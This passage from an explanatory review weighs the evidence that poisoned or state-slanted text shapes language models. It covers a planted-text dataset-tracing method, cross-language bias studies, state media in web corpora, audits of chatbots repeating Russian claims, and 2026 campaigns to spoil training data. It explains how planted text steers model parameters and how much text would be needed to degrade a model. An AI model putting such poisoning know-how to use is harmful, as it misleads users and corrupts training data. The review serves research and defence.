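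*Winter Soldier*, by Bouaziz and colleagues, applies the same principle to planted training text. In its hypothetical scenario, Alice publishes a dataset and wants to know whether Bob trains his model on it. She picks a secret prompt and a secret response at random. A program then designs the planted text so that training on it moves the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair would, although neither sequence appears in the text. Alice then gives Bob's model the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the secret response appear among the model's ℓ most probable predictions.

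If a model was not trained on Alice's dataset, each token of her secret responses has a probability of ℓ/V of appearing among the model's top ℓ predictions, where V is the size of the vocabulary. With ℓ = 20 and the experiment's vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, this is about 0.04%. Four secret responses of five tokens each give Alice 20 tokens to check. The probability that ten or more of them would appear among the top 20 predictions by chance is about 2 × 10⁻²⁹.

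In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the actual result was even more extreme, with a probability (p) of about 10⁻⁵⁵. Planted text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the polluted models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. For comparison, Bouaziz and colleagues used two methods to try to show that the model had trained on 1,000 ordinary samples from its training data. These gave p = 0.025 and p = 0.865.

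Alice has an advantage over an investigator because she chose the signal beforehand. She tests one hypothesis instead of 1,000, and no natural bias favours a string of random tokens. She also knows the signal was deliberate, because she planted it. An investigator who notices a strange answer first and then calculates how unlikely it was can't rule out chance as easily, since a model gives many answers and some are bound to look strange. A signal like Alice's can show that a particular dataset reached a model, but it can't show what somebody else planted.

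The method also has practical limits. A standard quality classifier rated all the planted texts as low quality, so a developer could easily filter them out. Alice has to know which tokens Bob's model uses and must add the text before she publishes the dataset. Bouaziz and colleagues tested models straight after pretraining, so it is unclear whether the secret would survive post-training.

### Taiwan's status in two languages

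Ko's study shows how hard it is to get from an effect to a cause in models that people actually use. In February 2026 Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in English and in traditional Chinese. They included whether Taiwan is a country and who governs it. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and sovereignty and avoided a list of phrases associated with the Chinese government. The score therefore measures agreement with one side of a political dispute. These are the results for the six Chinese models:

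| Model | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| MiniMax M2 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The low scores are a clear effect, but the difference between languages, on which Ko bases the argument about intent, is much less certain. Only three of the six models did worse in English than in Chinese, two of them by a single question. Ko expected text from the Chinese web to make answers in Chinese more favourable to Beijing, and took the opposite pattern as a sign that developers had tuned their models to influence English speakers.

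Ko tested the five models with the largest differences between languages, and only DeepSeek Chat's was significant, with p = 0.046. It passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and none the other way round. The test Ko used relies on an approximation that is poor for so few cases. If each of the four differences were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way with probability

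$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4=12.5\%$$

so an exact test finds no significant difference, even before any correction for having tested five models. The claim that 15 of the 17 models showed language bias is also too high, because five of them got identical results in both languages.

Ko lists several possible causes but didn't examine any training data. Chinese-language text on the web comes largely from mainland China, where the state controls the media. The place codes could have spread one side's wording. Taiwan's strict copyright law may keep local writing out of training sets. Some of the effect may not come from training. Qwen3 Max returned error messages for several questions, which suggests a filter in front of the model. Because Ko reached all the models through one online service, the results don't separate what a model learned from what a filter blocked. A first step toward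 separating them would be to run downloadable versions of the models without the service.

The paper is inconsistent about intent. Its abstract says the pattern "suggests intentional optimization to propagate PRC narratives", but a later section calls this speculative and says "we cannot definitively distinguish intentional propaganda training from alternative explanations". Even proof that the tuning was deliberate would point to the developer, who may be complying with Chinese law, rather than to an outsider who polluted the dataset.

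Better statistics don't close this gap. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), three Western models rated 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, ten times each. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian), the average was −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. Models were less pro-Ukrainian in the languages of countries where people view Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57) and more pro-Ukrainian in the languages of countries that give more aid to Ukraine (a correlation of 0.71 in absolute value).

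The effect is well established, with 67,200 answers and a similar pattern in all three models. Chupilkin suggests that propaganda in the training data may explain it, but the same correlation would appear if people wrote what they believed in their own languages and models learned from it. Weak command of a language may also contribute. The average closest to neutral, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, and a model that handles the language poorly might well give a statement a middling score. Chupilkin didn't trace any answers to training texts, and says that doing so would require examining those texts and testing how changing them alters the models' answers.

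## Has it happened to models in public use?

The slanted answers about Taiwan and Ukraine came from models in public use, but neither study traced the slant to training data. In many widely reported cases of "poisoned" chatbots, the chatbot probably found the false claim on the web while answering, rather than learning it from training data.

A chatbot with web access runs a search, and its software adds text from the pages it finds to the prompt. The model then chooses its answer according to

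$$p_\theta(\text{answer}\mid\text{question},\ \text{retrieved pages})$$

Dataset pollution changes a model's parameters through its training data. A newly published page can change a model's answer when the model retrieves it, but this isn't dataset pollution because the parameters stay the same.

Timing often shows whether a chatbot learned a false claim in training or retrieved it from the web. Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who published a web page falsely ranking tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app and other leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. No developer collects a page, trains a model on it and releases the model within a day, so the chatbots must have retrieved the page, although the post's title describes this as poisoning training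 data.

The remedies differ too. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research lab at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, points out that an operator can block a bad site from a chatbot's search results but can't do the same with text the model has already learned. Its claim that only full retraining would help goes too far, because ordinary post-training removed most of the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' largest model.

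### Chinese state media in training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough case that slanted training data have affected commercial models. Its argument links six studies of different kinds.

| Study | What it tests | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether text coordinated by the Chinese state is in a public corpus | A direct count |
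| 2 | Whether commercial models have seen such text | Inference from memorised phrases |
| 3 | Whether training on it changes a model's answers | An experiment on a small open model |
| 4 and 5 | Whether commercial models favour China more in Chinese than in English | An experiment on the language of the question, but not on training data |
| 6 | Whether the pattern appears in other countries | A correlation |

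The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They compared these with 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They counted two documents as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences to suggest copying, either from each other or from a common source. About 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24.0%, depending on the keyword. These higher shares matter more for a model's political opinions, since documents on unrelated subjects don't offset claims about the Communist Party.

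Waight and colleagues searched for text copied from Chinese Wikipedia in the same way and found that state-coordinated text matched 12 times as many documents. They also note that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, but that comparison leaves out Wikipedia text copied elsewhere on the web. Only 12% of the documents that matched state-coordinated text came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked those sites would have missed most of them.

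Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, so the researchers looked for phrases the models had memorised. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated text and 1,000 that were typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of each phrase, and counted the phrase as memorised if less than about 40% of the model's ending had to change to match the real one. The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as large a share as for the other phrases. The state-coordinated text was therefore probably in their training data, but memorising a phrase doesn't necessarily bias a model towards the opinion it expresses.

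To test the effect on opinions, the researchers continued pretraining separate copies of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and ordinary web text. After post-training each copy on the same English instructions, they had GPT-4o compare its answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a model that hadn't been trained on the Chinese documents. The copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. All three sets made answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the strongest effect, so neither the Chinese language nor the events covered can fully explain its influence.

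Once the models had trained on 64,000 documents, the researchers asked them in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The model trained on scripted news answered no and called China a democracy, while the one trained on ordinary web text answered yes.

This is the only study of the six in which the researchers changed what a model learned, and the conditions favoured a large effect. Llama 2 had been trained on very little Chinese, so the new articles had little to outweigh. The scripted run used only scripted documents, whereas such text made up at most a quarter of the documents on any of the political keywords in CulturaX. The model was also trained on these articles after all its other pretraining text, and recent examples tend to have more influence. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. The 80% figure measures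 how often answers shifted but not the size of the shifts.

### Commercial models in two languages

The shift in Llama 2 was strongest when the researchers asked questions in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, both of which share some tokens with Chinese. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, they should also favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English.

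The researchers asked commercial models the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that a judge couldn't tell each answer's original language. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5. On questions about China, they chose the originally Chinese answer as the more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

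With language models as judges, the Chinese answer won 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Correcting for the judges' errors with a sample of human labels made little difference. The pattern also held for questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

Only the language of the question varied, so the language caused the difference. The reason is less certain. Chinese text may favour the government because the state scripts some of it, because censors remove criticism, or because many people who write in Chinese hold those views. If the censorship were aimed at models, it would count as pollution by deletion.

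The last study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Waight and colleagues asked the models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models favoured its government in its own language compared with English. The result was similar when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison. The pattern didn't appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the models were not just more positive in some languages than in others. But countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in many other ways, so the correlation can't show that state media caused the difference.

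Waight and colleagues compare the process to data poisoning but say it doesn't require intent, and they believe the influence so far has been unintentional. A government that scripts news for its own citizens isn't trying to change a language model. A smaller test in the same paper suggests that official vaccine schedules, which are plainly not attacks, influence models in a similar way. The worry is that a government could now influence models this way on purpose.

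### Newer models and the media of 136 countries

Most of these tests used models that are now old, but Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, describes a retest on current ones. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom went with more pro-government answers (a correlation of −0.89). Every model still favoured Chinese leaders and institutions more in Chinese than in English. Newer models completed far more of the state phrases, but they also completed more of the ordinary phrases, so they may memorise more of everything.

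The retest repeated the memorisation test and the comparisons of languages and countries, but not the training experiment. It shows that the pattern has persisted through two years of new models, but adds no evidence about its cause.

A dataset published in October 2026 gives a better idea of how much text from state media could be in developers' training data. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a large filtered web corpus, for pages from news outlets that governments own, fund or control. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing copies repeated across crawls.

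Their most striking figure concerns English. Among state media pages, the share from outlets without editorial independence rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but the recent jump came mostly from independent public broadcasters, which began to block crawlers. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying the figures gives the controlled outlets' share of all English pages:

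$$0.36\%\times 0.39\approx 0.14\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.19\%\times 0.93\approx 0.18\%$$

So their share of the corpus barely changed, while much of the independent public reporting disappeared. The labels also depend on the year they were assigned. The "controlled" group includes Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, whose parent agency the underlying database reclassified in 2025. With labels from 2022, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

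State media are far more prominent in some smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, and controlled outlets account for nearly 60% of those pages in each language. In Chinese, state media supply only 0.2% of pages, much less than the 1.64% in CulturaX, partly because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, not copies elsewhere.

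They also tested how such articles affect a model's answers when it retrieves them. They asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries involved. Retrieving a country's state media moved answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. Adding state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2. They did not train any model on the articles, so the test does not measure the effect of the articles as training data.

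### How often do chatbots repeat Russian claims?

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, may well be aimed at machines rather than human readers. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet The Decoder, a technology news site, reports fewer than 1,000 daily visitors to one of the network's sites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network covers 49 countries and has spread at least 207 false claims. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His remark is a plain statement of intent, but it doesn't show who directs the network or whether the method works.

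The figure that made the network famous came from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories and found that the chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots tested on ten false claims from a wider range of news topics.

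Other audits count citations. In one by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 18% of answers cited Russian government sources or sites linked to Russian intelligence or disinformation, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. Nilsson-Julien reported in July 2026 that Gemini and other mainstream models were citing an outlet under EU sanctions (*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*).

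Two later tests had more reassuring results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, found that six chatbots debunked false narratives from Russia, China and Iran about three quarters of the time. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) asked five models 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives.

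| Audit | Questions | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez (March 2025) | On 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Answers that repeat the story | 33% |
| NewsGuard (January 2026) | On 10 false claims in the news | Answers that repeat the claim | Over 28% |
| Audit reported by The Insider | Neutral, biased and manipulative | Answers that cite a Russian source | 18% |
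| NPR (July 2026) | 30, on 15 false narratives | Answers that fall short of a full debunking | About 25% |
| Greene and Shapiro (December 2026) | 6,000, based on propaganda and on news | Answers that agree with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

### Why the rates differ

How often chatbots cite Russian sources depends on how the questions are worded. In the citation audit, Russian sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to manipulative ones. The overall figure of 18% is roughly the average of the three, and an audit with only neutral questions would have reported 11%.

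Half of NPR's questions assumed that the false story was true. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected that premise. Questions with false premises are harder than ordinary ones, and Google objected that they are rare. Greene and Shapiro generated their questions automatically from both Kremlin propaganda and news reports, and found even lower rates for the ordinary questions about Ukraine. Those ordinary questions are probably closer to what people ask, although they aren't a sample of real users' questions either.

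The precision of a result depends more on the number of separate claims tested than on the number of questions. In a test of ten claims, a single one that every chatbot repeats as true adds 10 points to the result. NPR's 30 questions and six chatbots gave 180 answers, or 12 for each narrative. If answers about the same narrative had a correlation of 0.3, the 180 would be worth only about 42 independent ones, and a result of 75% would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. An audit described in the Kyiv Independent is an extreme case because it used only seven questions. Alice, an assistant from the Russian company Yandex, reportedly endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers, or six of the seven.

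Greene and Shapiro's sample is much larger, with about three answers per question from each model. Their underlying paper, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, criticises earlier audits in its abstract for using few questions, not explaining how they were written, and ignoring the uncertainty in models' answers. But 90,000 answers are too many to score by hand, and automatic scoring makes errors. If their scoring missed a third of the answers that agreed with the Kremlin, a measured 10% would really be 15%, still less than half of 33%.

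Scoring rules also account for some of the gap. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed this test when it attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, although the sixth paragraph of the answer warned that no official source had confirmed the story. Greene and Shapiro measured separately whether an answer gave the Kremlin's view without correcting it, and found that more than half of the answers presenting that view also questioned it.

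None of these counts of false claims would detect a slant in answers that are factually correct. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) reports that models differ consistently in how they frame the war and what they call places, and that ordinary tests of factual accuracy miss these differences.

Chatbots also changed between the audits. According to NewsGuard figures quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions that chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% (18/69) to 35%. The share of all questions answered without the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the change to fewer refusals and to web access, which helped with some questions and did harm with others.

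Greene and Shapiro's low rate better reflects what people see when they ask ordinary questions about Ukraine. NewsGuard's higher rates measure how chatbots handle new falsehoods that few reliable sites have covered. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher quoted by NPR, has found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

The audits provide little evidence about training. All the chatbots NPR tested had web access, and a citation is direct evidence of retrieval. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the Pravda network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. To separate the effects of training from those of retrieval, a tester would have to ask the same models the same questions with web search switched off.

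### Government-funded text in a trained model

DFRLab searched training data directly for Russian and Chinese material. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. One monthly crawl has roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl, they would make up 0.002% of it. If they passed a developer's filters at Olmo 3's average rate of one document in 80, about 500 would remain.

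That might be enough to matter on a subject that almost nobody else writes about, but not on the war in Ukraine as a whole. DFRLab cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model, but that finding concerned a trigger, not claims about a familiar subject. DFRLab predicts that the articles "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses," but it hasn't measured any such effect.

The study tested whether the pretrained version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had memorized known articles. The researchers gave it the opening of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text. The model's training data end in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the researchers used older material.

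| Material | In Common Crawl | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Article by the Russian state outlet RT on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Nearly the whole text |
| Reliable Russian News, a site from the Russian Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | Nothing |
| Ordinary pages of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Pages without their text | Nothing |
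| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, on Glassbridge sites | Full text | Nearly the whole text |

Glassbridge's ordinary pages use code to load their articles, so Common Crawl misses the text, as it does with most advertisements. The results for Reliable Russian News are harder to interpret. Meta may have filtered the site out, or the model may have trained on it without memorising it, since models memorise only a small part of their training data.

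The RT article and the CGTN press release are evidence that government-funded text has reached the training data of a widely available model, but not that anyone wrote it for that purpose. The press release promoted a documentary about the Iraq War, and both texts date from early 2023, when journalists and ordinary readers were the obvious audience. DFRLab didn't test whether the model treated the story about the laboratories as true. The model could have memorized the article and also learned from many others that refute it.

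The Pravda network remains the clearest case of government-aligned content that seems to be written for chatbots. The evidence for its effects on trained models is its growing presence in a public archive, and includes no comparison of models trained with and without its articles.

### Campaigns to spoil training data

Some opponents of AI openly say they want to pollute datasets, so the usual doubt about intent doesn't apply. A project called Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, tries to get developers' crawlers to collect text that will make models worse. Futurism, citing a report in *The Register*, says its members work for major US AI companies, but this rests on a single source. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing movement that hopes to make future models too unreliable to use.

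The best-known success also relied on retrieval. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that posted an invented story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. The AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo gave this as fact to people who asked whether the president was dead, but it has since been corrected. If a model had learned the story in training, the error would have been much harder to fix. It would probably also have been less likely to occur, because the training data would have included many articles in which the president was alive. Reddit considers the group satire and has taken no action against it.

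Degrading a model's overall performance would take far more text. Poisoning 0.1% of a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 2's, would take 2 billion tokens, or about 2.4 million web pages of average length. Each of the group's followers would have to get about 52 pages past the filters. Software could produce that many pages, but if the text did no more harm than random noise, the damage would be hard to notice.

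A campaign would be more likely to succeed if it targeted a narrow subject. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that a group doesn't need to publish much on a topic to shift an AI's understanding of it. He compared the poison groups to companies that write web pages to get favourable mentions from chatbots. These companies have a commercial reason to choose subjects with little other text about them, such as their own products.

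Text from the 2026 campaigns could be in the training data of some current models, since Anthropic collected data for Claude Opus 5 as late as July 2026. But no published test has traced a loss of ability or a changed opinion in a commercial model to one of these campaigns, and such a test would require the developer's cooperation.
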